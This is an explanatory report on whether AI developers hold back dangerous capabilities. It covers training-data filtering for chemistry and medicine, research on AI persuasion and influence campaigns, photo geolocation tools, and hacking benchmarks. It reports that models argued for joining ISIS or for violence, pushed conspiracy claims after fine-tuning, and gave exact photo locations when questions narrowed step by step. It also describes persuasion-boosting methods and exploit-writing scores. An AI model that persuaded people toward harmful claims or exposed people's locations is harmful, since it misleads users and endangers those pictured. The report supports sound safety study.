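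The weak filter kept every article labelled as chemistry or medicine, yet the model trained with it was worse at predicting text in the neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything. This is because biology articles help a model understand those subjects. On history, culture and geography, both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one, because they were trained with the same amount of computing but less biology. A filter therefore mostly weakens a model in subjects close to the one removed, and a good average across all subjects can hide this loss.

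Weapons chemistry is a much smaller target than all of biology, so a precise filter should do less damage to a model's other abilities. But weapons chemistry is embedded in general chemistry, as biology is in medicine, and it lacks labels like Wikipedia's. Clean labels can help limit the damage. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences. This largely preserved performance on other proteins, although later fine-tuning restored what the models had lost.

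### Removing words instead of whole documents

Filtering can lose less useful text if it removes parts of documents instead of whole ones. A long article on farming may contain one sentence about a poison, and a document filter must either keep the sentence or discard the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, or word fragments. They built on an old observation that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from an English training set because a few of the documents contained French phrases. Short passages can evidently teach a model about things outside the document's main subject.

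The method starts with a classifier that flags tokens based on their context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can then apply either loss masking or removal to the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves a token in the text but gives the model no training signal for predicting it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal worked better, although it leaves gaps in the text.

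Rathi and Radford didn't test data filtering on weapons chemistry. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, too few to show meaningful results on dangerous abilities. They instead tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is a fair stand-in for separating other closely related subjects. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. With token filtering, biology scores fell slightly, and scores in less related subjects did not noticeably fall.

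They also measured how much the filter slowed learning, by comparing a model trained on filtered text with unfiltered models of various sizes:

slowdown = computing used on filtered text / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, which is encouraging because the models that cause concern are much larger.

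The factor of 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line, so it indicates a very large effect but isn't a precise measurement. The models tested span about two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four, so the matching unfiltered model would have been far smaller than any trained in the experiment. The figure also applies only to someone who keeps training on the filtered text. An attacker would instead add the missing medical text, which is easier.

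When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens, up to half of all the text in their trials, but the model then gets worse at everything. Medicine is also an easy test case because it has a large specialised literature and distinctive vocabulary. The sentences that matter for a chemical weapon are probably fewer and look more like ordinary industrial chemistry. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" and warn that it is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses.

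Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative to filtering training data, developed with the research company AE Studio. Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants a second version for vetted scientists has to train it separately. The alternative, called GRAM, adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, changes only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for approved users.

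In tests of GRAM on models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a group of weights worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with no loss of general performance. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, so chemistry has yet to be tried. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure whether it will. It also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. If so, some abilities in chemistry are likely to be among them.

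### Exam answers and laboratory skill

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions or from measuring how well a model predicts text, not from laboratory work. Someone making a chemical has to notice that a step has gone wrong and work out why, and people learn much of that skill by practice and seldom write it down. Filtering the training data can't remove knowledge that was never in it. A model with a low exam score could also still help someone who is stuck halfway through a procedure, because general reasoning about chemistry may be enough to find the fault.

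The question format also affects scores. OpenAI made a set of 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures harder and more realistic by removing the answer options, so that a model had to find the error and propose a correction itself. All the models scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. On a separate virology test with answer options, the models all beat the human average of 40%. The two tests cover different material, so the format can't explain the whole difference, and neither score should be read as a measure of practical skill.

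Rathi and Radford also asked their models common health questions and had another model grade the written answers. Token filtering cut correctness by a factor of ten or more. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Written errors like this are stronger evidence of missing knowledge than wrong multiple-choice answers, but the test still measured explanation rather than practical skill.

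For its Nova Premier model, Amazon paired automated tests with "uplift" studies, which examine whether people achieve more with the model's help than they could with public tools and research. Amazon's danger threshold is a model that would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy such a weapon reliably. In the automated tests, Nova Premier and another Amazon model, Nova Pro, differed more on the two benchmarks that concentrate on procedures, so a test of recalled facts alone would have understated the difference. Chen and colleagues had the matching filtered and unfiltered models that an uplift study of filtering would need, but they tested them only on text and exam questions. It is still unknown whether a novice would get less far with the filtered model than with the unfiltered one.

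## Has anyone chosen not to maximize persuasion?

No large developer appears to have said publicly that it could have made a model more persuasive and decided not to for safety. The large developers have tested models for persuasion, written rules about it and trained models to refuse some requests for it. A developer could realistically make this choice in post-training, when it decides whether to reward a model for changing people's minds. Filtering the training text is unlikely to keep a model from learning persuasion, since almost any argument in the text can teach it.

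### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a model that has instructions to win them over. A randomly chosen control group has no such conversation, or chats about something neutral. The capability metric is the difference between the groups at the end:

persuasive effect = average final agreement (persuasion group) − average final agreement (control group)

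If the first group ends at 58 and the second at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers would also count changes the model didn't cause, such as people reconsidering because someone asked them twice. An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people switched sides.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes quicker tests of deep research, a model that browses the web over many steps and writes a long report. For one test, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and had human raters grade replies by people and by models. In the other two, the tested model either plays a con artist asking another model, GPT-4o, for money or tries to make GPT-4o say a secret word. OpenAI reports that deep research's forum replies beat a random human reply roughly 80–90% of the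 time. Deep research obtained a payment in 36% of the con-artist games and won 24% of the word games, while the smaller o3-mini won 62% of the word games.

None of these tests measures whether a person changes their mind. A model can also do well on one and badly on another, so a developer that wanted to limit a model's persuasiveness would first have to decide which test to use.

### Ability and willingness

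A model that can persuade may still refuse to try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, that measures whether models try. The model under test is told to convince a user of a claim. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the claim is at most 20 out of 100. A third model judges whether each reply tries to shape the user's beliefs or intentions, regardless of whether it succeeds. Simulating the user let the team test claims that would be unethical to argue to a real person. The benchmark's 600 claims fall into six categories and range from harmless opinions about cake to incitement to kidnap.

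Many models followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued for hitting strangers with a wrench. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a post on the results, reports that even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused 10–40% of the plainly harmful topics, and almost none after the team fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

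The team reported Gemini's behaviour to Google, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme claims less often, by over 50 percentage points. That is an improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't show that Gemini became less persuasive. Only measuring a model's effect on people's beliefs could show that its developer had left the ability itself unoptimized.

### What optimization adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how far training can raise a model's persuasiveness. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues. Participants could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. A month later, 36–42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

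Bigger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in pretraining computation adding about 1.6 points. The team also trained directly for persuasion. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations from an earlier experiment made no reliable difference, but reward modelling worked better. The team trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. In two open models, this increased the effect by 2.3 points, about a third of the starting effect of 7.3.

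The study's headline gain from post-training, up to 51%, is a best case. For commercial models, reward modelling added only 0.6 points to a starting effect of 9.8, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also regard the gains from their method as a lower bound, because it compared only replies written with the same persuasion strategy.

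This kind of reward modelling does not change the persuading model's weights, so a customer with enough conversations to train the reward model could apply it to a model whose developer never trained it to persuade. It made a small open model with 8 billion weights at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Prompting requires even less. The team compared eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

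The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasion between conditions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Reward modelling lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points without making them more persuasive.

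The falsehoods may be a side effect of saying more. When the team told a large open model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer that trained a model for persuasion would therefore probably make it less accurate unintentionally. Training for accuracy instead might not make the model any less persuasive.

Combining the best model, instructions and training gave an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the combination's estimated effect was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The 6.5-point difference between the combination and the average condition is a rough measure of what someone could gain by trying hard with the models of early 2025. Part of that gain comes from instructions any user can type,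 so a developer who chose not to train for persuasion would not remove all of it.

### Commercial models against experts

More recent models, given the fact-based instructions, are already more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did.

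Speed and length seem to account for the AI's lead over the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. The team then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, and limited a version of the AI to human speed and length. The coached debaters and the limited AI scored the same, while the unrestricted AI scored about four points higher than both.

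This suggests that a developer could limit persuasion without changing the model's weights, by restricting the length and speed of replies when a conversation turns to politics. But people also use these models for long, quick, factual answers, and anyone running an open model could ignore the limit. A developer could hardly weaken the model's ability to gather and present facts without also making it worse at ordinary tasks such as explaining a tax form.

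### What OpenAI decided

The case that looks most like restraint is OpenAI's release of deep research. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in early 2025 but did not offer it through the API, the service that lets other companies build a model into their own software. According to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*, the company said at the time that it would offer the model only in ChatGPT until it had rethought how it handles persuasion.

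OpenAI soon withdrew that explanation. According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the company said it had worded the document incorrectly and that its persuasion work was unrelated to the API decision. The revised system card omits the explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI later made its deep research models available through the API.

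It is therefore unclear whether concerns about persuasion delayed anything. OpenAI had rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which its own rules allowed it to release, and argued that the model was poorly suited to a mass campaign because it was slow, expensive and wordy. Even if the first explanation was true, OpenAI restricted who could use the model and did not change how persuasive it was. It also added new refusals for political persuasion tasks and extra monitoring for influence operations, both of which govern how the model is used.

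OpenAI's rules at the time did include something close to a limit on persuasive ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, it could release a model only if it rated each risk, after safeguards, as medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if it rated each risk as high or lower. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, so a "critical" rating for persuasion would have stopped development. OpenAI had committed to stop only at that extreme, and deep research never required it to.

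In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

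Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or addressing it through its usage rules. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the list of risks it was still researching. The objection matters because usage rules, unlike the old framework, cannot require a developer to stop improving a skill.

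The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* sets a firm limit in which OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic life. A model could fully comply and still be the most persuasive ever built. OpenAI also acknowledges in the document that its released models do not yet fully reflect it.

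### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic decided

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of ability at which a model may become seriously dangerous without extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). When Axios asked how Google was addressing the danger, a representative said the company was tracking the ability and had developed new tests.

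Google DeepMind (2026) has since published a study that separately measures how well its models manipulate people and how often they try. Some participants used a model explicitly instructed to steer them, some used a model without that instruction, and others used no AI. The company calls its danger level for manipulation "exploratory". The April 2026 edition of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still covers harmful manipulation, but it groups the precautions against misuse under security and deployment and has no heading for leaving an ability untrained.

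Anthropic tests whether its models argue equally well for opposing sides by comparing their answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposite political viewpoints. It reports that Claude Opus 5 improved most on tasks that ask it to take a position, such as writing a persuasive essay, and refused less often than its predecessor. Anthropic wants good essays for either side, which is sensible but gives it no reason to limit how persuasive they are.

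All three companies can measure persuasion, and published research shows how to increase it. None has publicly said that it considered making its models more persuasive and decided against it for safety reasons, though they may well have made such decisions privately. Quite possibly, nobody at these companies has built a reward for changing voters' minds, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the reason was caution or lack of interest.

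### Running an influence campaign

Persuading one person is only part of a propaganda operation. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes a test in which the model must run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions between social groups. It has to open accounts using phone numbers and email addresses it finds, write posts, read the replies and keep going after the platforms ban some accounts. In some runs, the operator changes the goal halfway through.

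Anthropic runs this test on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. It runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. Opus 5 scored 23.5 on discouraging voters and 26 on inflaming divisions. Opus 4.8, the previous model, scored 21 and 24. The finished models refused both tasks.

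Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. The test gives marks for carrying out the operation, and no real person reads the posts or changes their mind, so the model's seemingly high score of 26 out of 32 doesn't show that it can persuade people. The description of the test doesn't give a score that would worry Anthropic. The gain over Opus 4.8 may come from general improvement in long tasks, much as hacking skill can rise without special training. It could also be partly noise, since Mythos 5, a stronger model overall, scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on inflaming divisions.

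### Gains nobody aimed for

An ordinary update can make a model more persuasive. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both probably used about the same amount of pretraining computation. That difference is larger than the study's estimated gain from using 100 times as much pretraining computation. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed its post-training, but it doesn't publish enough about the process for outsiders to identify the cause.

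One possible route is training on user approval. When people rate a model's answers, a convincing wrong answer can get a higher rating than a hesitant right one, and training then makes the convincing style more common. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Persuasion* that such training can also produce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Whether it also makes models better at changing minds is less certain, because flattering people often means endorsing what they already believe.

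Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harmless persuasion. They used arguments on everyday topics from an existing dataset, after removing the 280 deceptive ones. They ran the Attempt to Persuade benchmark without telling the model to persuade anyone. On conspiracy theories, the model argued for the false claim in 59% of conversations, up from 23% before the training. On plainly harmful claims, attempts to persuade rose from none to 4%. One reply suggested that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary.

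The experiment used one small model and counted attempts to persuade, so it doesn't show that the model became more convincing. Some unprompted attempts are also welcome. The original model tried to persuade in 91% of conversations about harmless facts, where it was correcting users who doubted, for example, that light travels faster than sound. Even so, the result suggests that if developers train a shopping assistant or a companion to be persuasive, the habit may spread to subjects they never considered.

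### Uses worth keeping

A less persuasive model would also be worse at some useful work. Kowal and colleagues give the example of helping people quit smoking, and cite earlier studies in which conversations with models weakened belief in conspiracy theories or made people more willing to be vaccinated. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised over three times as much in real donations for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Since the same skill can be used to talk people out of conspiracy theories or into them, developers have some reason to restrict how models are used instead of making them less persuasive.

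But a developer that declines to train a model for persuasion need not remove the persuasive ability it already has. Ordinary models change minds without such training, and a doctor's chatbot could still use accurate information to encourage a smoker to quit. The developer would lose only the extra persuasiveness that optimization adds, and would avoid the false claims that tend to accompany it. However, a propagandist could use the ordinary model too, which weakens the safety case.

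## What happened when precise photo geolocation was withheld?

Photo geolocation means using what a picture shows, such as road markings, plants and buildings, to work out where it was taken, without the GPS coordinates that phones often store in the file. Three Stanford students built PIGEON, one of the best models for this, and kept it private because of the risk of misuse. General-purpose models soon gave the public much the same ability, although few of their makers seem to have set out to build it.

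### Why distance matters

Researchers measure how far each guess lands from the true location, then count the guesses that fall within a fixed distance *d*:

accuracy at *d* = photos placed within *d* km / all photos tested

The usual distances include 1 km (roughly the right street), 25 km (the right city) and 200 km (the right region). A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. At 25 km it covers about 2,000, and at 1 km about 3, which a person could search on foot for a particular house. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Mission* (2025), warn that a location accurate to within a few kilometres can reveal a home or a secret meeting place, and that accuracy within 1 km makes stalking and harassment easier.

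Many harmless uses need much less precision. A family sorting old holiday photos may only want the name of the town, and a journalist can expose a mislabelled war photo by showing that it comes from another country. But a journalist confirming which building was hit needs as much precision as a stalker does.

### How PIGEON worked

PIGEON was inspired by GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a scene from Google Street View and mark its location on a map. The students collected 100,000 locations from the game, with four photos of each, facing in different directions (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, *PIGEON*). They started with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, and trained it further on their photos, using automatically written captions that gave details such as the region, the climate and which side of the road people drive on.

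Models are poor at predicting coordinates directly, so PIGEON first chooses among areas of the map, called cells. Many earlier systems used rectangular cells. The students instead merged neighbouring administrative districts until each cell contained enough training photos, and split crowded districts around clusters of photos. They never merged districts across a national border, since road signs and markings often change there.

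They also gave the model partial credit for near misses. During training, each cell had a target value:

target = exp(−(*D* − *D*₀) / 75)

Here *D* is the distance in kilometres from the photo to the centre of that cell, and *D*₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell has a target of 1, while a cell whose centre is 75 km further away has a target of about 0.37. This teaches the model which cells are close together. Finally, PIGEON compares the new photo with training photos from its five most probable cells and picks the best match. This step raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%.

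On 5,000 new Street View locations, the finished model named the right country 92% of the time. It placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km, but only 5.4% within 1 km. In 458 matches against human players, it ranked in the top 0.01%. It then won all six matches against a leading professional, whom The Decoder's *This AI knows where you took which photo* identifies as Rainbolt.

The students trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on more than four million photos from Wikipedia and the photo-sharing site Flickr. It needs only one ordinary picture, so it would have been more useful to a stalker than PIGEON, which uses four views of the same spot.

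### What the students kept back

The students published a paper and their code, but not the trained weights of either model, citing the risk of misuse. They noted that no system, including theirs, could reliably find the right street yet, but they worried about what would happen as precision improved. KQED reports that they held back the full model over concerns including stalking and government surveillance.

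Like OpenAI with Voice Engine, the students withheld a finished model rather than leaving its ability unoptimized. They described the method in enough detail for a competent team to build something similar.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told KQED that a student project this good "makes you wonder what could be done by, for example, Google". Google had 220 billion street-view images at the time, but its feature for estimating a photo's location used a catalogue of only about a million landmarks. KQED gives no safety reason for this limit. Google may have been holding back deliberately, or it may have seen little demand for more.

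### GeoSpy closes to the public

GeoSpy, a specialist geolocation tool from the Boston company Graylark Technologies, was open to anyone for months. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some users asked for help stalking particular women. The founder pushed back against these requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* covered the closure in January 2025.

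Graylark kept selling the tool to police, so this is a case of gated access. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* names the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles police as buyers. The public version identified a city or area but not a street, according to heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*. But police can get a specific address, sometimes from an indoor photo with no window in view, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*.

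### General models catch up

People turned away by GeoSpy could use other tools. In February 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested general vision language models on Street View scenes in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*. Many had a median error below 300 km without training for the task. In April, using OpenAI's newest reasoning models, including o3, to locate photos became a viral trend, according to *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that o3 did much better than non-experts in a test on 50 highly private selfies.

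The best-known figure from that year comes from Liu and colleagues, whose system, ETHAN, placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km. They fine-tuned a general model on photos with known locations and told it to reason like an expert player, working through road markings, vegetation, vehicles and architecture before guessing. ETHAN's result therefore shows what a general model can do with a little extra training. The same paper has better evidence of what a model can do without that training. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o placed 20.7% within 1 km, close to GeoSpy's 25%.

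| System | Photos tested | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGEON | Street View, four views each | 5.4% | 40.4% | 78.3% | Haas and colleagues |
| PIGEOTTO | Flickr (YFCC4k) | 10.4% | 23.7% | 40.6% | Haas and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Public test sets | 20.7% | 42.3% | 66.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| GeoSpy | Public test sets | 25.0% | 53.2% | 74.0% | Liu and colleagues |
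| ETHAN | Outdoor photos | 28.7% | 59.2% | 91.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| o3 | Sensitive photos, mostly of people | 25.0% | 37.7% | 41.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Sensitive photos, mostly of people | 28.7% | 43.2% | 48.6% | Yang and colleagues |

Scores from different sets of photos can't be compared directly. ETHAN's set excludes indoor pictures, which are often the hardest to place. Its results also need some caution because the paper gives an average error of 499 km, but the full set of shares it reports would allow an average of at most about 340 km. The scores for o3 and GPT-5 probably understate their ability because refusals counted as misses.

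*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with the students' work because it used the same Flickr photos, of which PIGEOTTO had placed 10.4% within 1 km of their true locations. In November 2026, without any tuning for the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% within that distance and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%.

The real gap may be wider. Three quarters of those test photos come from photographers whose other pictures are in the Flickr collection usually used to train specialist systems, including PIGEOTTO. A system trained on it can score well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers' pictures from the database of GeoRanker, another specialist system, the share of photos it placed within 1 km fell to 12.1%. Removing a similar number of random pictures left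 the share at 25.1%. However, the training data for Gemini and GPT may also include some of these public photos.

### Refuse, answer vaguely or leave the data out

The developer of a general model could train it to refuse requests for a precise location. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which introduces another geolocation test, recommends this. Yang and colleagues examined how current models handle such requests, using 1,200 photos that people had labelled with the right response: no location, the city or country, or the exact place. When asked directly where a photo was taken, GPT-5 was too precise for 47.6% of the photos and too vague for 7.1%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which refuses most sensitive requests, was too precise for only 11.5% but too vague for 39.2%. A model that is too vague might refuse to name the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower because a tourist is standing in front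 of it.

Refusals also depended on how the user asked. o3 named the exact place for 35% of the photos whose owners had apparently not meant to share their location when it was asked a single question. When the researchers asked for the country first and then narrowed the question step by step, the figure rose to 97%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 7% in both cases, so not every model has this weakness.

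A developer could instead limit every answer to the city, and software can enforce such a limit fairly well. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models given suitable instructions were about as good as specially trained ones at detecting when a conversation had revealed a country or city. Detecting finer details, such as a restaurant's name, seemed to require special training.

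A city is often the wrong level of detail. Of 1,198 photos from the set that Yang and colleagues labelled, people wanted the exact place for 473, no location for 485, and a city or country for only 240. A fixed limit would suit about a fifth of these photos, though the set deliberately favours sensitive ones. The limit would still make stalking harder, because a stalker would have to search a whole city instead of a few streets.

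In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ways of matching the level of location detail to the photo, using four small open-weight models. Adding a privacy policy to the instructions mostly made answers vaguer overall. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the share of answers that were too precise fell from 41% to 24%, but the share that were too vague rose from 21% to 41%, so the model matched human judgement slightly less often.

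Fine-tuning worked better, raising Llama's agreement with the human labels from 39% to 61%. Steering, the team's own method, reached 54% without retraining the model. It reads the model's internal activity before the answer begins, estimates how much detail suits the photo, and then pushes that activity towards more or less detail. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level of detail for every photo, between a quarter and a third of the answers were still wrong. Anyone running an open model can switch steering off, so it mainly suits models that stay on a developer's servers.

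The most fundamental option is to leave location data out of training. A developer could remove coordinates and place names from image captions, avoid street-level photo collections, and not reward the model for accurate guesses. No large developer appears to have said that it did this for safety, and none of these tests compares models trained with and without such data. Not rewarding accurate guesses would be easy and might prevent gains like ETHAN's. Removing the underlying knowledge would be much harder, because a model that can read a Portuguese shop sign or recognise a eucalyptus tree already has useful clues to location. It needs the same knowledge to translate a menu or describe a landscape to a blind user.

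### What keeping PIGEON private prevented

The students didn't make their two strong geolocation models free to download, but the public could already get nearly the same accuracy at the distances that matter most to a stalker. GeoCLIP, an open model presented in 2023, placed 9.6% of the Flickr photos within 1 km when Jiang and colleagues tested it, compared with 10.4% for PIGEOTTO. PIGEOTTO beat earlier systems on those photos by 0.1 percentage points at 1 km and by 12.2 points at 750 km. So the students mostly withheld an improvement in finding the right country, which is more useful for sorting holiday photos than for finding someone's home.

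The students' decision to withhold PIGEON's weights also had no effect on general models, which learned geography through spillover from broad training. It did prevent others from fine-tuning PIGEON on the streets of a single city to make it more precise there, though someone with the same aim could have started from GeoCLIP.

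## Does a capability stay low if nobody trains for it?

Leaving an ability out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays low. General models became good at working out where photographs were taken, although few of their makers seem to have aimed for it. Hacking is the best ability for studying how far such a skill can rise, because Anthropic and the Chinese lab Moonshot have disclosed what they did about it in training and how their models then scored. The ability rose steeply in both cases, and Moonshot's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much its restraint limited the rise.

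### Anthropic's choices in 2026

Anthropic first tried to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7, apparently with modest effect. A test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, suggests the same. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 12 contracts with flaws that real attackers had already used. On one contract, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then withholding from the public, succeeded. Opus 4.7 could therefore do something its predecessors couldn't, despite Anthropic's attempt to reduce the skill.

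After releasing Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next model, Sonnet 5: not training it in hacking. The company attributed whatever hacking skill Sonnet 5 had to its general capabilities. It was more explicit in the system card for Opus 5, released on 24 July, which states, "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks."

Developers may train a capability without meaning to. A large collection of programming exercises may contain security problems that nobody included to teach security skills, and a model will learn from them anyway.

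### How far Opus 5 rose

The same system card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the stronger model that only approved organisations can use. It uses several tests that measure different parts of a hacker's work, all run with the safety filters off.

OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test of how well a model finds flaws in software. The model gets an up-to-date open-source program and a place to start looking, with no hint about what might be wrong. The test covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. A model earns partial marks for making the program fail in a dangerous way and full marks for taking control of it.

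In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that an older Claude model had found in an outdated version of the browser. It has to turn one of them into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should forbid. Anthropic switches off some of the browser's defences and runs 250 trials.

ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, also starts from known flaws. It uses 41, all since repaired, in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The benchmark divides exploiting a flaw into 16 steps that a program can check. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code they like. Anthropic tried each flaw ten times, for 410 runs.

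CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. The model works in a simulated network with monitoring that responds to it and simulated employees who vary in alertness. Anthropic used nine of the challenges.

A simple way to compare the results is to ask how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 the new model covered:

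gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

On the Firefox test, for example, this is (52.4 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8), or about 55%.

| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox | Trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench | Full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
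| CyScenarioBench | Average share of challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic released Opus 5 eight weeks after Opus 4.8. Although Anthropic did not deliberately train it to write exploits, Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits at almost six times the rate of Opus 4.8. Full exploits on ExploitBench, which had been rare, occurred in about a quarter of runs.

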